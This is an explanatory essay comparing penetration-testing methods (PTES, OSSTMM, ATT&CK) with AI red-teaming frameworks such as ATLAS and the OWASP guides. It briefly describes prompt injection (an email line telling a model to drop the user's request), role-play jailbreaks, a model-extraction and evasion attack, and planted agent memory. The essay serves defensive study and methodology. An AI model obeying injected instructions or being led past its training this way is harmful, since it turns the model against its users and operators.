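# Shared methods and open tools in AI red-teaming, compared with penetration testing

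## Penetration testing, AI red-teaming and what a mature trade would show

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system. The owner and the testers agree a scope, and the testers try to break in within it and report the weaknesses they find so that the owner can fix them. AI red-teaming is an attempt to make an AI system fail or cause harm, in order to learn how it can fail. Penetration testers have spent two decades recording their methods in manuals, catalogues of attacks, ranked lists of risks and free software. AI red-teamers now have counterparts to all of these. Inferring that a trade is mature from its shared methods takes several steps, any of which can fail.

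### From war games to chatbots

Security firms sell several kinds of authorised attack, and the boundaries between them are loose. Happe and Cito (2023), in *Understanding Hackers' Work*, interviewed twelve professional testers, most of them in Central Europe, about their work. In a vulnerability assessment, one person typically spends two to four days checking many machines for known flaws, largely with automated tools. A penetration test examines a single target in depth and takes one or two people five to ten days, mostly of manual work. Red-teaming, in the security sense, takes three or four people a month or more. They pursue a specific goal, such as reaching a particular server, rather than trying to find every weakness, and they work covertly because the exercise also tests how the defenders respond. The interviewees disagreed about where a vulnerability assessment ends and a penetration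 test begins.

The term "red-teaming" comes from the military. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency took up the idea in the 1980s to probe classified computer systems. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had a military or security background. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then.

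Red-teaming took on a broader meaning when it was applied to AI. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The flaws included harmful or discriminatory outputs. AI red-teaming therefore also covers content harm, which comes from what a model says, such as hate speech or dangerous advice, and involves no breach of a computer system. A penetration tester who has copied a bank's customer records has clear evidence of a flaw, but an AI red-teamer may have only a paragraph of text, and someone must then decide whether it is harmful.

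Prompt injection is a common attack on language models. It is text placed in a model's input that the model treats as instructions, against the wishes of its operator or user. *The distractible LLM* gives a harmless example in which a user asks a model to check a draft email, and a line in the draft asks the model to forget the request and tell a short joke about pirates. The model has no built-in way to separate the user's instruction from the text it is supposed to check. The example is harmless because one person wrote both, but the same attack could do harm if a stranger wrote the email and asked for the contents of the user's inbox.

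A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot never to swear, and a user gets it to swear by asking for the lines of a foul-mouthed sailor in a play. The user is the attacker, and no third party's text is involved. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, makes the same distinction. The web page *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes him as saying that an attack is prompt injection only if trusted and untrusted text are combined. Willison (2024) complained that people keep confusing the two terms. This makes test reports harder to compare, because the same finding (a weakness or failure that a tester reports, with evidence) can appear under two names.

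### Procedures, taxonomies, ranked lists and tools

A codified method is any written or programmed statement of how to test. There are four kinds, and they differ widely in how much they leave to the tester's discretion.

A procedure sets out what to do and in what order. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a short one for security testing. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) calls for at least three phases: planning, execution, and a closing phase in which the testers look for root causes and write the report. The best-known longer procedures are the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES) and the Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual (OSSTMM).

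A taxonomy is a catalogue that sorts attacks or harms into named categories. The US non-profit organisation MITRE maintains ATT&CK for attacks on computer networks and ATLAS for attacks on AI. Both have two main levels, tactics and techniques. A tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage, such as getting hold of passwords, and a technique is a way of reaching it, such as guessing them by brute force. NIST (2025) instead arranges attacks on machine learning by the type of learning method, the stage of the system's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A tester who knows every entry in a taxonomy still has to choose what to try. Happe and Cito make this point about ATT&CK, which they call a taxonomy and not a full attack methodology.

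The best-known ranked lists of security risks come from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes a Top 10 for web applications and newer lists for language models and AI agents. Ranking saves time by showing which risks to worry about first, but it also draws attention away from risks that don't make the list.

A tool is software that runs the test. Metasploit is the classic tool for penetration testing, and NVIDIA's garak and Microsoft's PyRIT are two of the main free tools for AI. A scanner is a tool that runs a stock of known tests against a target and reports which succeeded. The judge, which can be a person, a rule or another model, decides what counts as success. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempted attacks that the judge counts as successful.

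Saying that "the field has shared methods" is vague without specifying which kind of methods and how closely people follow them. Two testers who share only a taxonomy use the same terms but may do entirely different work, while if they run the same scanner with the same settings, its author has made most of their choices for them.

### The argument from shared methods

Scarfone and colleagues recommended a repeatable, documented methodology because it gives security testing consistency and structure. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues similarly that AI red-teamers should adopt the rules of engagement, realistic attacker modelling and mature tools that their colleagues in security use. Both recommendations seem sensible, but they lead to results that a client or regulator can rely on only if three premises hold: testers who share methods work in similar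 ways, testers who work in similar ways find similar problems, and findings that agree can be trusted.

Testers who share a method may still work differently. Happe and Cito cite a 2019 study by van den Hout, who found that only one of the penetration-testing methodologies reviewed had spread widely, and that testers did not follow its advice on working in a structured way. In Happe and Cito's own interviews, everyone who described testing web applications combined a checklist with free exploration, in no fixed order. When explaining how they choose where to attack, all twelve interviewees mentioned experience and eight mentioned intuition. One described an organ that tingles when an operation looks fishy. Twelve interviews in one region cannot show how common this is, but they do show that a checklist can leave much to the tester's judgment.

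Similar work need not lead to similar findings either. Testers, unlike attackers, have limited time, as Scarfone and colleagues note, so two people working down the same list at different speeds will stop in different places. Software does not remove the problem. The interviewees reported that tools for the same job differ widely in what they cover, so they run several and merge the results by hand. In AI red-teaming, findings can also differ because language models usually choose their words partly by chance, so an attack that worked once may fail later with nothing changed.

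Findings that agree are not always trustworthy, because two testers can share a blind spot. Happe and Cito warn that testers may find weaknesses where they habitually look and miss many elsewhere. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI exercise in which people working under time pressure kept returning to the same area of risk because harmful outputs were easy to get there. Their results would agree but reveal very little about the rest of the model. Two teams will also confirm each other's false alarms if they use the same classifier to judge outputs and it mistakes a sarcastic refusal for compliance.

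Disagreement between teams is not always a bad sign. A client who hires two teams and gets two lists of real weaknesses with no overlap has learned more than one who gets the same list twice, and also knows that neither list was complete.

A mature trade would have frameworks, but also records of what testers did, trials in which different testers attacked the same target, and some targets with planted or already known weaknesses. Reviewers could then check the testers' findings against those weaknesses as well as against each other.

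### Measuring agreement

Repeatability means that the same tester or tool gets the same findings when they repeat the test. Reproducibility means that different testers or tools get the same findings on the same target. Repeatable results may not be reproducible, since a scanner can return an identical list every night and still miss most of what another scanner reports.

The simplest measure of agreement between two testers is overlap, the number of findings they share divided by the number of different findings they made in total. Say tester A reports 12 weaknesses, tester B reports 10, and 4 appear in both reports. Together they found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different weaknesses, so the overlap is 4/18, or 22%.

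The same numbers give a rough estimate of how many weaknesses there are in all. Ecologists use the method, capture-recapture, to count fish: they catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Here A's findings are the marked fish. A had already found 4 of B's 10, which suggests that A's search picks up about 40% of what is there. If 12 findings are 40% of the total, the total is 30. In general:

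estimated total = (A's findings × B's findings) / shared findings = 12 × 10 / 4 = 30

With 18 known, about 12 would still be waiting for an attacker.

The estimate assumes that the two searches are independent, so that A's finding a weakness makes it neither more nor less likely that B finds it. Shared methods can easily break that assumption. Suppose the system has 30 weaknesses, and A and B both follow a checklist that covers only 15 of them. A still finds 12 and B still finds 10, all on the checklist. If their searches are independent within the checklist, they will have about 8 in common. The overlap rises to 8/14, or 57%, and the estimated total falls to 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. That implies one weakness is still undiscovered, although 16 actually are. The checklist makes the testers look more reliable and the system look safer, but it doesn't help them find the 15 weaknesses it omits.

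Obvious weaknesses have the same effect even without a checklist, because everybody finds them. If the testers divide the work between them, they share few findings and the estimate comes out too high instead. If they share none, the formula divides by zero. The estimate also depends on someone being able to tell when two findings are the same. In software, they can often do this by pointing to a line of code. It is harder when two differently worded prompts get the same forbidden answer from a model, which one team may log as one weakness and another as two.

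Success rates don't measure how much two tools' successes overlap. If two tools are tested on the same 100 forbidden requests and each succeeds on 40, both have an ASR of 40%, but they may have succeeded on the same 40 requests or on no request in common.

### What reviewers say about AI red-teaming

Reviewers of AI red-teaming have mostly complained that people in the field do not agree on what the activity is. Feffer and colleagues looked at six public exercises, including Microsoft's on Bing Chat and OpenAI's on GPT-4, and surveyed the research literature. They found no consensus on scope, structure or criteria for success. Some companies ran one round of testing and others ran several. The testers could be hand-picked experts, crowdworkers or other language models, and the choice affected which risks got attention. The organisers of only three of the six exercises published examples of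 the harmful behaviour their testers had found.

Majumdar and colleagues (2025) repeat the finding about scope, structure and criteria. They also object that AI red-teaming has shrunk from questioning a whole plan to looking for flaws in a finished model. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a research synthesis with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that red-teaming has an advantage over fixed benchmarks because testers can adapt their attacks to the system they are testing. They also report doubts about whether it can produce reliable and reproducible results. The outcome can depend heavily on the team's members and instructions, the number of attack rounds and whether the model has access to tools. They caution that finding nothing does not necessarily mean the risk is low.

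The agreement among these reviews is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of them rely on the same source. Majumdar and colleagues cite Feffer and colleagues for the lack of consensus, and Bengio and colleagues cite the same paper for their doubts about reproducibility. Other writers give similar descriptions, however. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) says that AI red-teaming "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation", though in practice its main aim seems to be to cover everything that could go wrong. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) calls the current use of the term overly broad and notes conflicting views on what red-teaming is and when it works. Microsoft's team acknowledges in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that many questions about how to run such an operation are still open.

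Researchers disagree about whether AI red-teaming should copy security testing. Sinha and colleagues think it should, because most AI products are a model wrapped in ordinary software and an attacker will target whichever part is weakest. They acknowledge that others think AI is different enough that a structure taken from cybersecurity would hold the field back. Majumdar and colleagues also favour borrowing from security testing, but concede that its practices may not transfer to systems that behave probabilistically.

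The case for borrowing rests partly on a comparison of 99 papers on AI red-teaming with 69 on its cybersecurity counterpart. The AI papers reported no work on several standard stages of an engagement, including agreeing on goals and rules before testing starts. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what commercial teams do, and researchers may skip such formalities because they have no client. Still, Sinha and colleagues list the lack of formal procedures first among the things AI red-teaming is missing, and procedures were the first thing penetration testers wrote down.

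## PTES, OSSTMM and the first procedure guides for AI red-teaming

A group of security practitioners began the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES) in early 2009, after a discussion about whether penetration testing had any value. They wanted buyers and testers to know the minimum a test should provide. According to PTES's *FAQ*, about six people started the project and almost twenty came to the first meeting in person. Most of the twenty members PTES lists worked for security firms, but a few came from companies that buy tests, such as Avon Products.

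The standard was still new in December 2011, when Rapid7's *Metasploit and PTES* described its founders as testers fed up with the lack of guidance. It seems to have changed little since. An unofficial copy, PTES's *The Penetration Testing Execution Standard*, is labelled version 1.0 and says version 2.0 is "in the works soon". The security company Fluid Attacks uses version 1.1, from 2014, according to its *PTES*. Parts of the text are unfinished. A passage on recording keystrokes leaves open whether it is legal to capture an employee's private chats, with the note "anyone know?", and an entry on managers as a possible threat stops mid-sentence.

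The Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual (OSSTMM) is older than PTES. Pete Herzog started the manual and directs its publisher, the Institute for Security and Open Methodologies (ISECOM). Fluid Attacks' *OSSTMM3* dates version 3.0 to December 2010, and ISECOM still presents the manual as a core project. PTES describes how to run an engagement from the first phone call to the final report, whereas OSSTMM is an attempt to make security measurable.

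### The seven phases of PTES

According to SecureLayer7's *pentest methodology stages*, NIST's 2008 guide divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. PTES has seven phases and covers most of them in more detail.

PTES's *Pre-engagement Interactions*, which covers the first phase, separates the scope (what to test) from the rules of engagement (how to test it). It lists questions for the client. For a network test, these include how many addresses to attack, whether to work outside business hours, and what to do after breaking in. For a building test, they include whether the guards carry weapons. Testers must check that the client owns every target, since an address on the list might belong to a hospital. They must also get permission from any outside company that hosts the client's systems, and cannot begin until the client has signed a document authorising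 the test.

Much of this protects the testing firm from lawsuits and unpaid work, but it can also affect the findings. PTES gives the example of a firm that charges $1,000 per address to test a hundred addresses. If the firm charges the same $1,000 to test one complicated application, it has far more work to do for the money, which gives it a reason to do the work badly.

In the second phase, intelligence gathering, testers collect information about the target. PTES's *Intelligence Gathering* sets out levels of effort. Level 1 consists mainly of running automated tools, and suits clients who need a test to comply with a regulation. Level 2 adds manual analysis and a good understanding of the client's business. Two firms can therefore both follow PTES and learn very different amounts about the same company.

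Threat modelling, the third phase, means working out what an attacker would want and who that attacker might be. PTES's *Threat Modeling* leaves the choice of model to the tester but requires it to cover the client's assets, its business processes, the groups that might attack it, and what those groups can do. In one example, a tester notices that the customer records stored by the application under test share a database server with staff records, so an attacker could use the application to reach both. Testers must also be able to apply the model again "with the same results", but PTES includes no trial to check whether any model meets this requirement.

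In the fourth phase, PTES's *Vulnerability Analysis*, testers should set the depth and breadth of their search for weaknesses to suit the client's goals, then confirm that they achieved that depth and breadth, for example by checking that every machine was switched on during the scan. PTES also warns about two ways of miscounting. Counting the same flaw once for each tool that reports it makes the system look more dangerous than it is, while squeezing many flaws into the categories of a top-10 list makes it look safer.

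PTES gives testers the most freedom in the fifth phase, exploitation, when they break in. PTES's *Exploitation* recommends a "precision strike" based on the earlier research instead of trying every known attack. It lists routes from phishing to attacks on wireless networks, but says the list is far from complete and the value of a test comes from creativity. A separate technical guide names specific tools and explains how to use them.

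Once inside a machine, testers work out how valuable it is and what else they could reach from it. They can do the most damage at this stage, and the rules become strict again. PTES's *Post Exploitation* requires them to record every change they make, undo it if they can, and tell the client about anything they could not undo. They must encrypt the data they collect and destroy it once the client has accepted the report. They may not delete logs without authorisation.

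For the last phase, PTES's *Reporting* requires an executive summary and a technical report. The summary explains the overall risk and gives a plan for repairs. The technical report covers the scope, the attacks that worked, the ones that failed, and what the client's defences detected. Testers must identify the process that failed, not just the software that needs an update: "Root Cause is never a patch". But PTES encourages firms to use their own report format and lets them choose how to score risk.

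PTES is therefore most prescriptive about the contract, the handling of the client's systems and the contents of the report. It gives much less guidance on which attacks to try, where two testers are most likely to differ.

### OSSTMM and its security score

OSSTMM applies one method to five "channels" through which an attacker might reach a target: people, physical access, wireless signals, telecommunications and data networks. The tester counts the openings in each channel and the protections around them, then combines the counts into a score called the rav.

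The score has three components (Wepfer and Herzog, 2015). The first, which the manual calls porosity, is the number of openings. These include targets an outsider can see, points where an outsider can interact with them, and places where one system trusts another without checking its identity.

The second ingredient is controls, which come in ten types and two classes. Class A controls act directly on an interaction. They are authentication, indemnification (such as a legal warning or insurance), resilience, subjugation (the owner, not the user, decides how the interaction takes place) and continuity. Class B controls protect the process around the interaction. They are non-repudiation, confidentiality, privacy, integrity and alarm.

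The third ingredient is limitations, or things that have gone wrong. A vulnerability lets an attacker in or keeps legitimate users out. A weakness is a flaw in a Class A control, and a concern is a flaw in a Class B control. An exposure reveals information about the target, and an anomaly is something the tester cannot explain.

If there are no limitations, the formula in version 3 of the manual reduces to:

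P = [log₁₀(1 + 100 × openings)]²

C = [log₁₀(1 + 10 × controls)]²

rav = 100 + C − P − (P × C) / 100

Suppose a company has one server visible from the internet, with two services that anyone can try to connect to, making three openings. Each service requires a password and encrypts its traffic, which makes four controls. P is then 6.14 and C is 2.60, so the rav is 100 + 2.60 − 6.14 − 0.16 = 96.30. Without the passwords and encryption, it would be 93.86. A vulnerability in either service would lower the score through a further term.

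A score of 100 means that controls balance the openings and limitations. An attack is still possible at 100, and a score of 96.30 does not mean that 96.30% of attacks would fail. The score also does not depend on what the server is for, so it would be 96.30 whether the server held the payroll or the canteen menu.

The rav also depends on how thorough the tester is. If the tester overlooks one of the two services, the count falls to two openings and two controls, and the rav rises to 96.35. Overlooking a vulnerability raises it too. Two testers can apply the formula correctly and still get different scores because they found different things, and the less thorough tester may report the better score.

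Herzog had much greater hopes for the formula. Announcing its release, he wrote that companies in France, Germany, Italy and Switzerland were already having their systems certified, and that the method "works where risk fails" (Herzog, 2010). The manual promises measurement free of assumptions and anecdotal evidence. *The Vacuity of the Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual* (2020) argues that security is not something an organisation can have more or less of, and that the rav is an empty abstraction.

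That criticism matters most when someone uses the rav to compare different organisations. A team that measures the same network in the same way every year could still learn from a sudden drop, but it would have to stick to one version of the manual. ISECOM warns that version 2 scores are incompatible with version 3 scores, and that some scores from early drafts of version 3 need recalculating.

### How testers used the manuals, and what clients received

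*The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem* (Knowles, Baron and McGarr, 2016) examines how penetration testing worked in practice. The study drew on 46 interviews with 54 people, nearly all in the UK. Thirty-two sold tests, 15 were clients, and the rest came from bodies that certify testers or set standards.

None of the 32 sellers followed a single published method. Sixteen mentioned OWASP's material, ten OSSTMM, six PTES and three NIST. Some seemed to be naming influences rather than describing a procedure. One said "We're aligned to OWASP" and another described the firm's method as "A combination of everybody's". The count for PTES may overstate its popularity, since three of the sellers had worked on the standard. One seller dismissed NIST's 2008 guide as "old and invalid", although new rules for the payment card industry had recently made it more prominent.

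Happe and Cito interviewed twelve testers several years later and found more structure, at least in some jobs. Two of the twelve called penetration tests "catalog-based". Such tests have a narrow scope, and clients commonly provide a separate copy of the system that testers can safely break. Tests of internal networks, by contrast, take place on live systems, assume that an attacker is already inside, and often aim for administrator control of the whole network. How closely testers can follow a list seems to depend on the job, which they and the client agree on before the attack starts.

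Knowles and colleagues found problems mostly at the beginning and end of an engagement. At the start, firms followed similar steps to agree a scope, usually with a questionnaire, but they meant different things by "penetration test", so clients could not tell what they were buying. Some firms' tests did not, by default, include exploiting weaknesses. Clients also had reasons to keep the scope small. Several public bodies that needed a government-approved test said that others like them deliberately left systems out, because any problem the testers found could count against them.

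The reports that clients received at the end varied widely in quality. One client described them as "Often basically a Nessus output in PDF format" (Nessus is a widely used vulnerability scanner). Firms scored the severity of flaws differently, so clients struggled to compare reports from different firms or to see whether their security was improving from year to year. Only seven of the 32 sellers said they analysed root causes. Nine included a proof of concept, such as a command that the client could run to check whether a repair had worked. Some sellers suggested that firms left it out because a client who could check the repair would not need to pay for a retest.

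Knowles and colleagues concluded that the penetration testing industry needed standards for terminology and reporting more than for the testing itself. An earlier account of the same interviews, *Analysis and recommendations for standardization in penetration testing and vulnerability assessment*, also recommended guidance on using penetration tests as evidence in security audits.

Their conclusion has an important weakness. They knew that testers disliked the idea of standardising technical work, so they focused the study on other parts of an engagement. This made them more likely to find problems at the beginning and end than in the middle. They also did not give several firms the same system to test, so they could not say whether differences in method led to differences in findings. The complaints about scope and reports are still persuasive because both sellers and clients made them.

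The Bank of England's *STAR-FS Penetration Test Report Specification*, from 2024, sets detailed minimum contents for reports on simulated attacks against financial firms. It requires one summary for the board and another for technical managers. A table lists each attack scenario, whether the testers achieved its objective, and whether the firm helped them. The record of help matters because breaking in from the internet demonstrates something different from starting with network access that the firm provided.

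Each finding also gets two ratings on five-level scales. The impact rating ranges from no control over the target to full control. The "speed of impact" rating reflects how easily an attacker could do the damage given the firm's defences. The Bank puts less emphasis on likelihood than a traditional risk rating would, because it assumes disruptions will occur. Testers still have to use their judgment, but a reader can compare two reports without first working out what each firm means by "high risk".

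### Procedure guides for AI

The first AI guides to play a similar role to PTES appeared in 2025. OWASP published its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* in January and its *AI Testing Guide* in November. In May, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published the *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide*, which covers agents, AI systems that can take actions such as sending emails or running code. NIST also published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in 2025, but it does not set out a testing procedure.

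These guides mostly divide the work by what testers should examine, not by when they should do it. The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* covers the model, how a developer has built it into a product, the surrounding infrastructure, and the behaviour of the whole system in use. The *AI Testing Guide* similarly divides the work into application, model, infrastructure and data. Its test cases include example inputs and describe the responses that would indicate a weakness. The Cloud Security Alliance's guide lists twelve categories of threat, including attacks on an agent's permissions and memory, and gives steps for testing each. All three are partly taxonomies, and they are more helpful than PTES for deciding what to try.

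PTES's first phase also applies to AI, but the questions are different. An address usually identifies a server well enough, but "the company's chatbot" is a much vaguer target because the developer can replace the model or rewrite its hidden instructions overnight. The tester and client need to record the model version, the instructions, the filters and any tools the model can use. If the product runs on another company's model, they may also need that company's permission, as PTES requires for a cloud host. The AI papers that Sinha and colleagues reviewed lacked this phase, so it may be the part of PTES most worth borrowing.

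In intelligence gathering, an AI red-teamer would find out which data an agent can read and which actions it can take. Threat modelling has a direct counterpart in both OWASP guides. But PTES's list of possible attackers, which includes competitors, organised criminals and nation states, is too narrow for content harm, which can happen without an attacker, such as when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to someone who asked an honest question.

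In AI red-teaming, PTES's fourth and fifth phases, vulnerability analysis and exploitation, tend to merge. A penetration tester can notice that a web server is out of date and then decide whether to break into it. An AI red-teamer usually finds out whether a model is vulnerable to a jailbreak by trying it, and an attempt that succeeds has already exploited the weakness.

Trying an attack once is often not enough. If an attack succeeds on 5% of attempts, a tester who tries it once has a 95% chance of missing it. If the attempts are independent, that chance is still 36% after 20 tries and falls below 5% only after about 60. A procedure for AI therefore has to specify the number of attempts, which PTES never needed to do. Otherwise, one tester may report a weakness and another may report none, even if they used the same prompts on the same model.

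Before they start, the testers also need to choose who or what will judge whether an output is harmful. PTES tells testers to confirm a scanner's results by hand, and for a network flaw this is often sufficient because a screenshot can show that they reached the database. There is rarely such proof that an output is harmful, so the client needs to know who or what judged it and by what standard.

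The closest counterpart to post-exploitation is in tests of agents. One of the Cloud Security Alliance's categories covers an agent's "blast radius", meaning how far the damage spreads once an attacker controls it. PTES's rule about undoing changes is harder to follow in these tests. If an agent has long-term memory, text that a tester planted could still affect what the agent does for a customer days later.

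AI red-teamers could adapt much of the Bank of England's specification for their own reports. The column for help from the client could show whether the testers had seen the model's hidden instructions or worked with its filters switched off. The reports would also need to include the exact prompts, the number of attempts and who or what judged the results.

PTES does not address the welfare of testers. Its list headed "Protecting Yourself" covers contracts, laws and the security of client data. AI red-teamers who test for content harm may spend their days reading descriptions of abuse or prompting a model to produce them. In its account of testing 100 products, Microsoft's team recommended that red-teamers be able to step away from such work when they need to and have access to mental health support.

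## MITRE ATT&CK and its AI counterpart, ATLAS

PTES gives testers little guidance on which attacks to try. ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on computer networks, partly provides this by recording what real intruders have done. ATT&CK, which Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?* dates to 2013, came out of a research project in which one team broke into part of MITRE's own network while another tried to detect the intrusion. The teams needed shared terms for what the intruders did. Much of the security industry has since adopted those terms, and MITRE built ATLAS in the same format to describe attacks on AI.

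### Tactics, techniques and procedures

*How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, USENIX Security 2024) gives the example of an intruder who erases a computer's logs with wevtutil, a Windows utility. ATT&CK calls this a procedure, meaning one specific way of carrying out a technique. The technique here is Indicator Removal, which covers many other ways of destroying traces. The tactic, or the intruder's goal, was Defense Evasion at the time of the study, meaning that the intruder wanted to avoid detection. Some techniques serve several tactics, and many divide into narrower sub-techniques.

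The current version of ATT&CK, v20, came out in October 2026. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), it has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for business networks, with separate lists for mobile phones and industrial control systems. It also describes 182 attacker groups, 971 pieces of software and 61 campaigns.

Several features made ATT&CK useful as a common language. MITRE draws the entries from real intrusions, so defenders know that attackers have used each technique. Each technique also has an identifier, such as T1070 for Indicator Removal, which people can use even if they describe the technique differently. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) explains that MITRE publishes numbered versions in a machine-readable format called STIX. Software from different companies can therefore load the same list.

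Public product tests helped too. MITRE has simulated attacks against security products since 2018, according to Palo Alto Networks' *The Essential Guide to the 2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*. Outsiders can study the results, as *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) does. MITRE insists that the evaluations have no winners, but vendors still advertise their results. Virkud and colleagues found 19 vendors that used ATT&CK in their marketing, 12 of which promoted their performance in the evaluations.

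### How security products use ATT&CK

Virkud and colleagues examined whether the same labels mean the same things in different products. In October 2022, they collected the detection rules of three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic. A detection rule is a search that raises an alert when a computer does something suspicious. Vendors tag most rules with the ATT&CK techniques the rules are supposed to catch, and the researchers gathered 2,251 tagged rules.

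A product "covers" a technique if at least one of its rules is tagged with that technique. Carbon Black covered 55% of the 191 techniques then in ATT&CK, Splunk 52% and Elastic 48%. The vendors themselves considered many of these rules unimportant. When the researchers kept only the rules that vendors rated as high-risk or above, Splunk's coverage fell to 25% and Elastic's to 26%. Carbon Black did not provide comparable risk ratings.

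Three researchers read MITRE's descriptions of the 53 techniques that none of the three products covered, to work out why. For 21, they found no effective way to detect the attack, often because a rule would set off too many false alarms. Another 13 involved infrastructure other than the individual computers that the products monitor. Eight took place on other organisations' sites, as when an attacker reads a company's social media posts. A vendor could raise its coverage by adding rules for many of these techniques, but the new rules might only give its customers more alerts to ignore.

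To compare the labels, the researchers looked for specific threats, such as a piece of malware or a criminal group, that the vendors mentioned in their rules. At least two products had rules for 37 of these threats. The products shared no technique labels for 19 of the 37 threats and agreed on every label for only one. Across all 37 threats, they agreed on 37 of 296 labels, or 12.5%.

Some of this apparent disagreement arises because a criminal group does many things, and one vendor may have written a rule for its phishing emails while another wrote one for its data theft. But the researchers also found different labels on rules that detect the same behaviour. Elastic and Splunk had almost identical rules for suspicious uses of nslookup, a program that looks up internet addresses. Elastic labelled the behaviour Command and Control, which covers how an attacker communicates with a machine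 they have taken over, while Splunk labelled it Exfiltration, or stealing data. An analyst could therefore draw different conclusions about the same intruder depending on which product the company had bought.

The researchers showed their results to MITRE, where one staff member suggested that the variety of labels could be good. This is plausible when the labels help an experienced analyst understand an alert, since an action can have more than one purpose, but it is harder to defend when a buyer uses them to compare products. A company that assesses security risks told the researchers that some of its customers took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure".

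Coverage would be a poor measure of security even if everyone used the same labels. A rule that detects wevtutil counts as covering Indicator Removal, although an intruder could destroy traces in many other ways. MITRE's guidance warns against this mistake, and its researchers have since examined the problem using 144 Windows detection rules. A summary published alongside Sundar's *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (2026) reports that ATT&CK labels alone did not show how deep or good the detection was.

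Counting techniques may be an equally misleading way to judge attackers. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic used ATT&CK to map a year of attacks in which people had misused AI. The study covered 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned, according to *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (Davison, 2026). Guru and colleagues concluded that the results cast doubt on the assumption that attackers who use a wider range of techniques pose more risk.

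### Whether analysts choose the same labels

Vendors write rules separately and for different customers, so a fairer test of ATT&CK is to give two analysts the same text and ask them to label the techniques in it. Researchers often report their agreement as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Several recent studies have found values around 0.7. In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026), two researchers labelled sentences from summaries of 83 real incidents and reached a mean kappa of 0.68 over 114 techniques, though 49 of those techniques did not pass the researchers' 0.7 quality threshold. In *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), two researchers reached 0.67 on the easier task of judging whether existing labels were correct. *CTI2TTP*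 (2026) reported 0.76, and its annotators had written guidelines for difficult cases and practised on examples.

In *CTI-HAL* (2025), two annotators read the same report on a phishing campaign. One made 22 annotations and the other 19. They had 11 in common and agreed on the label for 8 of those. The paper reports an agreement score of 0.67 for this comparison, using a statistic similar to kappa, and describes it as substantial. But the overlap is only 8 / (22 + 19 − 8), or 24%, when calculated as it would be for two penetration testers' findings. The annotators disagreed mainly about what to label, since 19 annotations came from only one of them and just three of the shared annotations had different labels.

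These studies suggest that analysts can apply ATT&CK fairly consistently if they work on the same project and follow the same guidelines. Vendors and testing firms don't usually work under those conditions, so a client who compares two firms' reports needs to see the commands as well as the ATT&CK labels.

### From ATT&CK to ATLAS

ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. It began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. Rubinlake's *MITRE ATLAS* describes the matrix as a partnership with 12 industry and academic research groups. Microsoft and MITRE vetted the first entries to make sure the attacks worked against deployed machine learning systems. MITRE relaunched the catalogue under its present name in 2021.

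Anyone who can read ATT&CK can read ATLAS. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* counts 16 tactics, of which 14 come from ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. The first covers an attacker's level of access to a model, from sending it questions to holding a copy of its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). The second covers preparations such as training a substitute model to practise on.

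A 2020 exercise by Microsoft's red team combined techniques of the kind listed in ATT&CK with those listed in ATLAS. The target was an internal model that allocated cloud computing resources. The team sent it enough queries to build a working copy, then found inputs that the copy handled wrongly. They used those inputs to make the original model approve requests it should have refused, without needing to touch its code.

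That attack is in ATLAS although no criminal carried it out. According to a MITRE fact sheet (2023), the catalogue draws on observed attacks and on "realistic demonstrations" by AI red teams and security groups. ATT&CK's standard of evidence is stricter. ATLAS also includes real crimes, including an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system that caused more than $77 million in losses.

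The table shows how ATLAS has grown. The first two rows come from the release notes in MITRE (2021) and MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The November 2025 figures are from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, which cites MITRE's changelog. The May 2026 figures are from CyberDefenders.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
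| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 |
| May 2026 | 16 | about 101 | about 70 | 57 |

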